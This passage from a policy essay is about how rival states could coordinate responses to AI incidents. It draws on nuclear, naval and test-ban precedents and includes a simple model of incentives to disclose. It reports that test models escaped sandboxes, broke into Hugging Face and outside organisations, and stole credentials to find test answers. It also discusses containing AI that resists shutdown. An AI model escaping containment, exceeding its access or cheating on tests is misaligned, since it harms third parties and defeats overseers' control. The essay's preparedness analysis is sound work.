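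The biggest difference from a nuclear device, which destroys itself when it explodes, is that an AI agent can be copied and may leave more copies behind than there were at the start. At full speed, a 100-gigabit connection, which Cankaya and colleagues describe as typical for a data centre, could carry a one-terabyte model in about 80 seconds. If A lets B watch it switch off one cluster, B knows only that the agent is no longer running there. To prove that no copies exist, A would have to account for every machine the agent could have reached, including those in other countries.

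Baker and colleagues think this might be solved by chips that keep a model encrypted and let it run only on other approved chips. A developer would have to adopt them before an incident, and they would not help with models that anyone can already download. Until such protection exists, B will have to decide what to disconnect without knowing whether the agent is still running elsewhere.

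## Responding across a hostile border

B has to respond without waiting for proof of what happened. It has to stop the agent and warn anyone else the agent might reach. Afterwards, somebody has to repair the weakness that let the agent in, help the banks recover, and decide when the emergency is over. B controls the machines at one end of the attack and A controls those at the other, so B needs more help from A for some steps than for others.

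### Stopping the agent

Gruetzemacher groups containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Within each class, the measures for an AI system that resists control differ from those for an accident.

| Class | If the system resists | If it is an accident | In the bank case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: at most a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | A's company shuts down one cluster; B isolates the affected machines |
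| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks | A closes a whole cloud region; B disconnects its banks from foreign networks |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Turning off power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Out of proportion to corrupted bank records |

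The measures against accidents trip at a preset level and reset quickly, like the automatic halts that stop share trading when prices fall too fast. Against a system that resists, officials instead authorise one measure at a time and keep it in place until they are sure the system can't spread. B can build automatic cut-offs into its own banks without talking to A, for instance by freezing payments when records change faster than staff could change them.

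Choosing the right class is harder. Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb is that the damage from the incident should be roughly as large as the damage from containment. B can work out the damage from a day without banks. But the agent's behavior if the banks stay connected depends on its abilities and on whether it has already ignored a command to stop, and A's engineers know much more about both. Without their help, B can still act, but it is more likely to close every bank over a minor incident or leave a dangerous agent connected.

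Gruetzemacher lists the lack of discussion of international coordination among the most significant limitations of his framework. He mentions pre-negotiated protocols for separating countries' infrastructure, but doesn't say who would give the order or how the other country should interpret it. Rivals could settle part of this without scientific cooperation by agreeing that either may cut its own network links to the other during an AI incident, and that doing so is not a hostile act.

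RAND's work on AI emergencies focuses on readiness. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments help protect model weights and the techniques behind them, and that developers build in security from the start. These measures make an escape less likely, but they also give A a reason to refuse B's requests for technical details of the model.

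Another RAND study, by Michael Vermeer, considers drastic global options, including shutting down the internet and using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics. The pulse would come from a nuclear explosion, so a rival that didn't know the reason could easily mistake it for the start of a war.

### What happened in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face shows how a response can go when the companies involved are willing to help each other. According to OpenAI (2026), two of its models found a way out of a closed test environment during a test of hacking skill, which they were taking with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on these models then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. They were inside parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July.

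Hugging Face stopped the agents without knowing whose they were. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

On 19 July an alert inside OpenAI's network led the company to investigate. A day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and its investigators had come across the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies could see that they were investigating the same incident only by comparing their evidence. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July. It reported that it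 had shut down the family of research models by 23 July, but it later found one more version and shut that down on 29 July.

The announcement prompted Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, the earliest in April, models had entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. It notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. SecurityWeek later reported a fourth incident, in a test built by the same outside partner.

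Hugging Face's experience supports the case for self-reliance, because a capable victim contained the attack days before anyone could tell it the cause. The Anthropic incidents weaken that case, because the affected organisations hadn't detected the intrusions and couldn't respond until somebody warned them.

A public disclosure can carry a warning abroad without diplomats. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, passed on OpenAI's findings on 31 July, ten days after the first announcement. That delay may be acceptable for general security advice, but it would be far too long for B's banks.

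### If Hugging Face had been Chinese

The first steps might have gone much the same, since Hugging Face needed nothing from OpenAI to close the weakness and rebuild its machines. But it did need a tool from abroad to analyse the attack. The safeguards on leading commercial models blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on their own machines. They worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and the analysis sent none of the stolen credentials outside the company.

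Xiao credits the Chinese model with helping to contain the incident, but Hugging Face describes using it to work out what had happened. Either way, an American company relied on a rival country's technology in an emergency, a dependence that Sherman highlights in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). The two governments had not arranged this help. It was available because the model's developer had already published it, and a ban on such models could take it away. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models at the time.

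The trouble would probably have started after containment. Between 16 and 20 July, Beijing would have known that an intruder had taken credentials and private code from a leading Chinese AI company, and that some of the traces led to the United States. Washington could not have explained this, because OpenAI had not yet made the connection. The eventual explanation, that the models were trying to cheat on a test, was true, but a suspicious government might well have thought it a poor excuse.

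The exchange that solved the puzzle would also have been harder. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared a few credentials and a server address. An American company might hesitate to send such data to a Chinese one during an investigation, and the Chinese company might not want to reveal what the intruder had taken. The two governments could agree in advance to let companies exchange this narrow set of identifiers during an incident. Security teams already know how to compare them, so this would not require joint research.

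OpenAI also brought in three outside organisations, all American, to check its account. The security company CrowdStrike examined what the models had done on the networks, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. The Chinese government would probably want at least one reviewer it had helped choose, so rival states should agree on a list of acceptable reviewers before they need one.

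### Telling a rival about a software flaw

The OpenAI agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in a program that stores and distributes software packages. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, the company that makes the program, and helped it test the repairs. If a rival's banks use the same program, the rival needs to know about the flaws too. But until the maker has produced a repair and customers have installed it, anyone who has a description of the flaws could use it to attack the program's users.

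Both governments have reason to collect such descriptions. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw it has found or keep it for its own use. If A gave B the full details of a flaw a week before the repair was ready, B could protect its own banks and then use the flaw to break into A's before the week was over.

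The risk is smaller if A tells the maker first and sends B only protective advice, such as which connections to block. B can follow this advice without learning how the flaw works. The maker then publishes the repair for all customers at once, and A sends B the technical details on the same day. Rivals could agree on this order in advance without showing each other any models or code.

Some risk would remain. B could learn where to look for a flaw from advice to disconnect a particular product. OpenAI concluded from the incident that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code, so a rival with such a model might need only that advice to find the flaw. Attackers can also compare a program before and after a repair to work out what was wrong, so customers who are slow to install the repair stay exposed. The safest flaws for A to report are those in software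 that only B uses. A loses a possible weapon by reporting them, but doesn't endanger its own banks.

Xiao wants the two governments to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities. The reported backdoor in Claude shows how easily a report of a flaw becomes an accusation. Sending the report to the maker before announcing it would also help prevent this.

### Accepting help from a rival

States adopted the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency in 1986, together with the convention on warnings. Under the assistance convention, a state can ask any other member for help, directly or through the IAEA, and must specify what it needs. The state receiving the request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it is free to refuse. Members also tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could lend.

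The state that asked for help directs the operation on its own territory, while the helpers directly supervise their own people and equipment. Both sides must protect confidential information they learn through the work and use it only for the agreed assistance. The helpers should try to coordinate with the host state before making public statements.

The rule on command would suit the bank case, because B's staff could keep control of the machines while A's engineers advised them by phone. The confidentiality rule would protect B less than it protected states after nuclear accidents. An engineer who helps repair B's payment systems learns where they are vulnerable, and keeps that knowledge even after promising confidentiality. B could reduce the exposure by asking A's engineers about the agent instead of letting them see the banks' systems.

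A government in serious trouble may still turn down a rival's help, as Moscow has done. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union declined the US government's offer of help but admitted Robert Gale, an American bone-marrow specialist who came privately. When the submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, Russia waited four days before accepting British and Norwegian help. All 118 people on board died, most of them probably within hours of the accident. In 2005, when a small Russian submarine became trapped off Kamchatka, Moscow asked for foreign help within about a day, and a British underwater vehicle freed all seven crew members.

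These cases are too few to calculate a rate, but they suggest that rivals' help is easier to accept when it comes from a private person or as a specific piece of equipment. Downloadable models like GLM-5.2 are easier still to accept, because nobody from the other country has to come with them. Wilkinson and colleagues propose rapid-response teams of technical experts drawn from allied countries that already share intelligence, but for an incident between rivals, a team from a third country might be more welcome.

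### Deciding that the emergency is over

OpenAI took a compromised server offline on 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, and resumed its tests two days later, before the threat was gone. On 8 July, agents began using a separate flaw to get out.

B can decide alone when to reopen its banks, and could bring them back one at a time while watching its logs. But it needs A to account for other versions of the model and anywhere the agent stored stolen credentials. The two governments might also disagree about when to restore their network links. If A thinks the emergency is over and B keeps blocking A's traffic for another month, A may suspect B of using the incident as an excuse for a trade restriction. They could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance on what must happen before the links are restored, such as replacing all the stolen credentials and then going a set number of days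 without a new incident.

### What each government has prepared

China has the more unified written framework. Its emergency response law divides the work into four phases: prevention, monitoring and early warning, response, and recovery. The 2025 emergency plan calls for "mass monitoring and prevention" of AI security incidents. Guidelines from that September apply the same four phases to generative AI services and recommend that providers automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

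*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes going further by requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures for dangerous models. This would strengthen the first two phases but do little to help officials during an attack. The paper compares such preparation to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

The American arrangements are more scattered. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the federal government to become able to detect and prepare for urgent AI threats, including loss of control. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing government playbooks for cyber incidents. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that uncertainty about the worst scenarios calls for better-informed policymakers and a fast response. In June 2026 the administration issued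 an order and a memorandum on AI security, which Xiao describes as promoting model evaluations and close cooperation with companies.

Americans have also rehearsed for an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as the senior committee of the National Security Council and recommended a response. Each government can hold such exercises alone, but its players then have to guess how the rival would react.

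Experts from rival states have begun to compare methods. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a visit to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, where they presented a method that draws on intelligence work to spot early signs of loss of control. They went as private researchers, so Chinese officials could hear about the method without either government having to endorse it.

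The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. Emergency response and cross-border exercises were also among the clearest gaps, though governments may have unpublished plans.

To a rival state, a government's most important domestic power is the ability to make a company act. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare emergency powers that take effect under defined conditions, so that officials can quickly demand data, temporarily restrict a system and open international channels. They also want courts and transparency rules to prevent abuse. If A's government lacks such emergency powers, it may be unable to switch off a system even if it answers B's call immediately.

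### Drafting the agreement before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues also propose that states draft crisis agreements now and keep them ready. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States led the drafting of this plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, years before governments were ready to adopt it. For AI, states would settle the scope and main duties in advance and write the rest as modules to suit different crises. They would leave the hard questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until they approved the agreement and brought it into force.

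One objection is that this postpones what rivals most need to settle. In the bank case, the question of who may shut down machines in A concerns sovereignty and comes up within hours. The objection is sound for containment, so a draft should at least include a default rule, for instance that each government shuts down machines only on its own territory and may disconnect from the other. The objection matters much less for the other steps, because rules on reporting flaws, exchanging identifiers and choosing reviewers do not require either state to give up control.

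Postponing enforcement is also less of a problem than it sounds. Neither of the 1986 nuclear conventions penalises a state that stays silent, yet governments still found them worth having. Penalties would have been hard to impose over the ruthenium cloud of 2017 even if the conventions had allowed them, because nobody outside Russia could prove what had happened at Mayak.

A more serious objection is that a crisis may make rivals less willing to sign. Wilkinson and colleagues expect agreement to be most likely when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally and its cause is clear. They attribute the poor international response to COVID-19 partly to disputes over the virus's origin and to governments' readiness to blame each other. The bank attack would hurt only B, its cause would be in dispute, and B would have an obvious country to blame. A draft agreement prepared for such a crisis might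 therefore remain unsigned. Chernobyl was different because the Soviet Union suffered badly from its own accident.

Rivals should therefore bring the easy modules into force before a crisis and keep only the difficult ones in reserve. Some of the work may not need a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. American and Chinese authorities both belong to it. In the bank case, central bankers who already knew each other could discuss which payments to freeze while their foreign ministries were still arguing about the agent.

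## Keeping the exchange alive when relations worsen

Central bankers can help only if they are still talking to each other when B's banks are attacked, which might be after a year of sanctions and cancelled visits. Governments have kept some technical exchanges going through a war and ended others over a single diplomatic insult.

### Seven exchanges under strain

| Exchange | Shock | What continued | What stopped | Likely reason |
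|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 (US and Soviet Union, later Russia) | Invasions of Afghanistan, 1979, and Ukraine, 2022 | Annual reviews in the early 1980s | Lavish hospitality after 1979; apparently the reviews after 2021 | Both navies feared a collision and wanted somewhere to complain |
| Maritime consultation agreement, 1998 (US and China) | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022; trade disputes, 2025–26 | Regular meetings since 2024 | Meetings from August 2022 to April 2024 | Beijing could cancel at little cost to itself |
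| New START data (US and Russia) | War in Ukraine | Russia says it still respects the limits, on conditions | Data and notifications in 2023, the treaty in February 2026 | The data mainly helped each side check on the other |
| Missile-launch notices, 1988 (US and Russia) | War in Ukraine | Notices in both directions | Nothing publicly known | An unannounced launch also endangers the country that launches |
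| Russian stations in the test-ban monitoring network | Nyonoksa explosion, 2019; Russia withdraws its ratification, 2023 | Data from 32 stations in late 2024 | Several stations in August 2019 | The data might have exposed a secret weapon |
| International Space Station | War in Ukraine | Joint crews | No core operation | Neither side can easily run the station alone |
| Nuclear-safety monitoring at Zaporizhzhia | Russian seizure of the plant, 2022 | International experts on site, local ceasefires | Ukrainian control of the plant | Both sides would suffer from a nuclear accident |

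The Incidents at Sea Agreement sets rules for warships and military aircraft that meet on or over the high seas. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of eight incidents around the *Harlan County*, a landing ship it had sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that American admirals considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that Moscow could then call the agreement broken and demand a new one, and that the review was the right place to complain about violations. The Americans went but declined the usual entertainment outside Moscow.

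Both navies benefited from these meetings. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that Soviet crews had stopped certain kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at a review. The Americans had in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) describes what appears to be the last review on public record, held nine months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

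Godek and Elmgren, who took the 1998 maritime agreement between the United States and China as their model, argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. But the maritime talks were regular and narrow when China cancelled them in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they did not resume for twenty months. *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*, an analysis on the Vietnamese South China Sea website Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, notes that critics consider the agreement non-binding and easy to cancel.

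The talks have held up better during trade disputes. Reuters reported a session in Hawaii in November 2025, as the two militaries restored contact after months of trade tension. Operators from both sides met in Honolulu in May 2026 to discuss unsafe encounters, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026). China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports another meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, which began two days after Washington tightened its chip controls. An AI dialogue on this model could probably survive a dispute over chips, but perhaps not a crisis over Taiwan.

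### Two kinds of missile notice

The United States and Russia provide an unusually clean comparison, because they ended one exchange about missiles and kept another during the same war.

New START required the United States and Russia to exchange a lot of information. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists a shared database of weapons, up to 18 inspections a year and recordings from as many as five missile tests on each side. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk. Russia stopped sending data and notifications when it suspended the treaty in February 2023. The United States withheld its data from March and its notifications from June (U.S. State Department, 2025).

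Although Washington stopped some notifications to Russia, the U.S. State Department (2023) announced that it would keep telling Russia about launches of long-range missiles under a 1988 agreement and about major strategic exercises under a 1989 agreement. It explained that most New START notifications had helped each side verify the other's compliance.

Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that New START ended on 5 February 2026 without an American reply to Russia's offer to keep observing its main limits. The two governments also lost the treaty's consultative commission, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, describes as an established channel for dialogue. On the same day, however, the US military announced that it would resume high-level dialogue with the Russian military, according to CBS News.

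Russia and the United States kept notifying each other of ballistic missile launches after the treaty ended. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) says both countries were still honouring the 1988 agreement in August 2026. The Russian foreign ministry confirmed that month that Russia sends the notices on a mutual basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

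The likely explanation is that a launch notice protects the sender. If Russia tests a missile without warning, American officers might mistake it for an attack, and Russia would suffer the consequences. A notice that a missile has left the factory mostly helps the Americans keep count of Russian missiles.

AI exchanges divide in much the same way. In the bank case, a prompt warning protects A from retaliation for an accident, while a monthly report on how well A's models perform on hacking tests would mostly help B judge A's strength. The two governments should put warnings and reports in separate agreements, so that a quarrel over the reports does not end the warnings.

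### The stations that went quiet

The worst failure among these cases happened without any diplomatic crisis. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees. Russia was probably testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that the international test-ban network's seven Russian stations for detecting radioactive material in the air began to stop transmitting two days later. By 13 August only two were still sending data. Two more had resumed by 20 August.

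Russian officials blamed communication problems for the stations' silence. Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, cites a calculation that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) counts four silent stations and reports that the Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the missile test. This evidence makes a deliberate shutdown the most likely explanation, though nobody outside Russia has proved it.

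Russia also told the IAEA that the 1986 notification convention did not apply, because the site was not a peaceful nuclear facility. A deputy foreign minister said that transmitting station data was strictly voluntary.

Withholding the data hid less than Moscow may have hoped. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher, said in Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding its data. Russia's own weather service then published a list of radioactive isotopes it had found in nearby Severodvinsk, which confirmed that the accident had involved nuclear fission.

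The same monitoring system kept working through a much larger political shock. Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty in November 2023, yet a year later it had opened another station and 32 were supplying data, according to dpa's *Russia cooperating with nuclear watchdogs despite ban treaty exit*. The Astana Times' *Nuclear Test Ban Body Maintains Meaningful Engagement with Holdout States* quotes Robert Floyd, head of the test-ban organisation, as saying in September 2025 that Russia remained committed to the treaty's purpose.

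An AI channel could have the same defect. It might carry routine messages through years of bad relations but go unused when an agent escapes from a secret military project.

### What kept the others going

Equal exposure explains well why the space station partnership has lasted. Russian equipment helps keep the station in orbit and the American side provides most of its electricity, so neither partner can walk away safely. Each also flies the other's crew members, so that someone on board can run each half of the station even if one type of spacecraft is grounded. NASA and the Russian space agency Roscosmos extended this crew exchange in November 2026 to keep the station operating safely, according to AiF's *«Роскосмос» и NASA продлили соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС* (2026). Sputnik's *美航空航天局计划将与俄航天集团的交叉飞行协议延长一年至一年半* (2026) quotes a NASA manager who says the partners usually settle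 such flights 12 to 18 months ahead. The head of Roscosmos expects the flights to continue until the station retires.

The maritime talks between the United States and China broke down in 2022, even though a collision would endanger both crews equally. Most encounters between American and Chinese forces take place near China, and Beijing may see the danger as a useful reason for American ships to stay away. Rivals therefore need to agree that the risk is a problem for both of them, and engineers cannot settle that by calculating the size of the risk.

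A narrow scope gives governments less to argue about. A launch notice needs little more than a date, a launch area and a target area, whereas New START needed long technical annexes. Yet the space station has survived, and it is one of the broadest joint projects rivals have run. China could cancel the maritime talks with little loss because they were narrow. A small AI channel would likewise be easier to cancel than a joint laboratory, though it would also be easier to set up.

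Countries also withhold information because of what it would reveal, but that can't explain every refusal. A country reveals little by announcing a missile test that foreign satellites will detect. But in July 2026 China fired a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific, and the US State Department complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and few details. The United States and 40 other countries then issued a statement calling for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, which China's ambassador rejected as political. China already exchanges launch notices with Russia, so secrecy is probably not its main objection. It may be unwilling to accept a procedure that the United States has drafted.

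Routine use keeps operators in practice, but thousands of routine messages didn't protect New START. Routine use of the test-ban network gives countries a stronger reason to stay. Floyd says they use its data every day for tsunami warnings and earthquake monitoring, so a country that pulls out also loses that data. An AI channel could offer a similar benefit if security teams used it to exchange advice on protecting against software flaws.

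A technical host can help rivals who refuse to deal with each other directly. The IAEA has kept experts at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station through more than four years of war. Karpenko's *На ЗАЭС прошла очередная ротация экспертов МАГАТЭ* (2026) reports that the agency's 37th team started work there in November 2026. The plant no longer generates power but needs electricity to cool its fuel. Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) reports that the agency was asking both sides to stop fighting nearby so that workers could repair a power line. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that this was the ninth such ceasefire the agency had sought, and that the plant had relied on its emergency generators 28 times.

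The agency keeps this access by not saying who attacks the plant. Its head, Rafael Grossi, says its technical mandate does not allow it to assign blame. Elmgren and Koh would accept the same limit for an AI channel. The agency's experience at Zaporizhzhia suggests that this limit can work, although its experts still depend on Russian forces to get in and out.

A host can do much less if it does not control the instruments, as at Nyonoksa, or if the instruments are not sensitive enough. In early 2026 a dispute arose over whether China had secretly tested a nuclear device in June 2020. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that the test-ban organisation had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart but said the data could not establish the cause. Its network can reliably identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or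 more. An honest host will sometimes have to give the same answer about an AI incident, and each government may then believe whatever suits it.

The launch notices survived the failure of New START because they rest on a separate agreement. The Incidents at Sea reviews also have their own agreement, but they appear to have lapsed anyway. A separate agreement prevents a dispute elsewhere from automatically ending an exchange, but officials still have to take part.

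The AI channel has no such protection yet, because the two governments negotiated it alongside trade. Elmgren and Koh want both governments to recognise it formally and include provisions for renewing it. A separate short document with a fixed date for the next review would let officials argue, as the Pentagon's lawyer did in 1980, that staying away could put the agreement itself in doubt.

### Whether science holds an exchange together

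Scientists often argue that their contacts keep rival states talking when politicians refuse to talk. The war in Ukraine is a fair test of this claim because it exposed many kinds of exchange with Russia to the same shock.

Scientific cooperation has not held up especially well when relations worsened. The European Space Agency suspended its joint Mars mission with Roscosmos within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the physics laboratory CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in 2024. Both were top-level collaborations with years of friendship behind them. The launch notices continued, though they involve hardly any science. The space station also continued, but its partners depend on each other for safety in a way the Mars partners did not.

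In both seismology and AI, scientific contact between rival states seems to have followed political relations more than it shaped them. American scientists installed seismic instruments in Kazakhstan in 1986, when the Soviet leadership already wanted better relations. The number of joint US-Chinese AI papers fell as relations between the two countries worsened.

Nobody can tell from this evidence what would have happened in the early 1980s without the scientists, and contact may help by preventing a break that would otherwise have happened. The seven well-known cases are also a poor sample, because exchanges that ended early are seldom written about.

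Science probably helps in two less direct ways. People who have worked together can restart an exchange quickly once their governments allow it, as the drafters of the nuclear conventions could after Chernobyl. Scientists also build the instruments that make concealment risky, and a government that expects to be found out has more reason to admit what happened. Lewis could dismiss the silence of the Russian stations because other countries had stations too.

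### When admitting an accident pays

A simple model shows how much this matters. It is illustrative, and nobody has measured its quantities for AI.

Suppose each side has a serious incident with probability p in any year. Telling the rival harms the sender by c, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and benefits the rival by b. If a side conceals an incident, the other discovers this with probability q and then ends the exchange for good. Each side values next year d times as much as this one, where d is between 0 and 1.

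In an average year, each side expects to receive a warning worth b with probability p, and to send one costing c with the same probability. The exchange is therefore worth p(b − c) a year. Added up over all future years, with each counting for less than the one before, that comes to d/(1 − d) × p(b − c). A side that conceals an incident saves c now, but loses this future value with probability q. Disclosure therefore pays if:

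c ≤ q × d/(1 − d) × p(b − c)

With b = 10, c = 1 and d = 0.9, p must be at least about 1.2%, or roughly one incident per side every 80 years, if the rival always discovers a concealed incident. If the rival discovers only one in five, p must be at least 6.2%, or one every 16 years.

| Assumptions | Lowest p if q = 1 | Lowest p if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 10, c = 1, d = 0.9 | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Disclosure costs three times as much (c = 3) | 4.8% | 24% |
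| The exchange has only an even chance of surviving each year anyway (d = 0.45) | 14% | 68% |

The last row shows how a political crisis can weaken the exchange even when incidents are no more damaging than before and warnings are just as useful. The crisis makes both sides doubt that the exchange will last, so neither has much reason to protect it, and it may collapse as a result.

When emergencies are rare, a government has little to lose by concealing one. If p is 1% and q is 0.2, concealment saves 1 and puts only about 0.16 of future value at risk. Certain discovery would raise the value at risk to 0.81, still less than the 1 saved, so with these numbers a channel reserved for disasters would fail however good the detectors were.

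Suppose the two sides also exchange minor reports and advice, worth a net 0.5 a year to each, and would lose these too. With p still at 1% and q at 0.2, the value at risk rises from 0.16 to 1.06, which makes disclosure marginally worthwhile. If better detection then raises q to 0.4, disclosure is worthwhile even if its disadvantages are twice as large. A government can improve detection on its own, by keeping better network logs and buying the means to trace attacks, but routine exchange needs the rival's help.

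A state's incentive to keep exchanging warnings also depends on whether both sides are equally exposed to incidents. Suppose a state loses 1 unit when it sends a warning and gains 10 when it receives one. If A has a 10% chance of an incident each year and B has a 1% chance, A expects to lose 0.1 units a year from sending warnings and gain 0.1 from receiving them, so it loses nothing if the exchange ends. The AI escapes that became public in 2026 came from American developers, so the United States could find itself in A's position unless Chinese developers have had unreported incidents.

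Some incidents are much more embarrassing than others, which may explain Nyonoksa. With p at 10% and q at 0.2, a government has about 1.6 at risk. It would report ordinary accidents, where the embarrassment of disclosure is 1, and hide an exceptional one, where it is 5.

The model underestimates how willing states are to send warnings that protect themselves. If A's call prevents retaliation that would hurt A more than the embarrassment of calling, c is negative and A should call even if it never expects a warning in return. The launch notices probably protect the sender in this way. A rule that a warning is not an admission of fault would lower c for AI warnings.

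A threat to end a useful exchange is hard to believe when the wronged state would also suffer. The test-ban organisation kept working with Russia after the 2019 explosion at Nyonoksa because ending cooperation would have deprived everyone else of Russian data. A smaller penalty may be more credible, such as the American refusal of Soviet hospitality in 1980, or a three-month suspension of technical visits while the emergency line stays open.

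### Testing an arrangement before it is needed

The IAEA tests the two nuclear conventions through exercises at three levels. ConvEx-1 checks whether national contact points can be reached and answer promptly. ConvEx-2 rehearses particular steps, such as asking for assistance. ConvEx-3, held every three to five years, simulates a severe emergency from the first warning.

More than 80 countries took part in the 2017 ConvEx-3 exercise, which simulated an accident at Hungary's Paks nuclear power station over 36 hours. In June 2025 the IAEA simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavoda station, and Romania's neighbours practised coordinating their protective measures with it. Such exercises can uncover an outdated phone number or a form that two countries fill in differently. The number of participants is a poor measure of success, because a country can take part and still misunderstand the message.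 Better measures are how long each country took to confirm a warning and whether neighbours gave their citizens consistent advice.

These exercises can lapse. The test-ban organisation planned a full field exercise for its inspectors in Namibia in 2026, the first since 2014 (CTBTO, 2026). Many of the people who took part in 2014 will have moved on. AI methods change much faster than seismology, so an AI arrangement would need a serious exercise at least once a year.

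Most AI exercises so far have been held within one country or among friendly ones. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, ran two tabletop exercises in 2024, where officials and companies discussed imaginary AI security incidents. It used the results to write a playbook for sharing information, published in January 2025. Like RAND's Robot Insurgency, these exercises could not show whether a Chinese official would understand an American warning, because they did not give one to a Chinese official to read.

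A joint exercise could test that. One team would play A and hold the company's log, while the other would play B and see only the banks' records. They could communicate only through the incident channel. The attack would be an accident in some runs and the work of criminals in others. In a few, A's government would have ordered the attack and would send a false message. Both countries could base the scenario on the Hugging Face attack.

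The organisers could also find out how much the shared science is worth. Half of the pairs would get only a message template, and the other half would also get agreed definitions and a guide to each other's tests. The organisers would then compare:

- the time from A's discovery to B's confirmation of the warning
- the share of fields that B understood as A intended
- how often B correctly told an accident from an attack
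- how many banks B disconnected without need

If pairs using only the template reached the right judgement half the time, and adding the definitions raised that to 80%, the organisers would need about 40 pairs in each group to be reasonably confident of detecting the difference. They could reach that number by running short exercises with junior officials and graduate students, and save the senior officials for one or two longer ones.

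Simulated accidents cannot show whether a government would hide a real one, or whether its operators would answer during a crisis. The two governments could at least test whether operators answer by sending unannounced messages at random hours throughout the year and recording how long each reply takes, including in the days after new sanctions or a dispute over Taiwan. If replies that usually take ten minutes stop coming after a new round of chip controls, the channel would probably fail in a real emergency too, and the governments could look for a different host before one happens.
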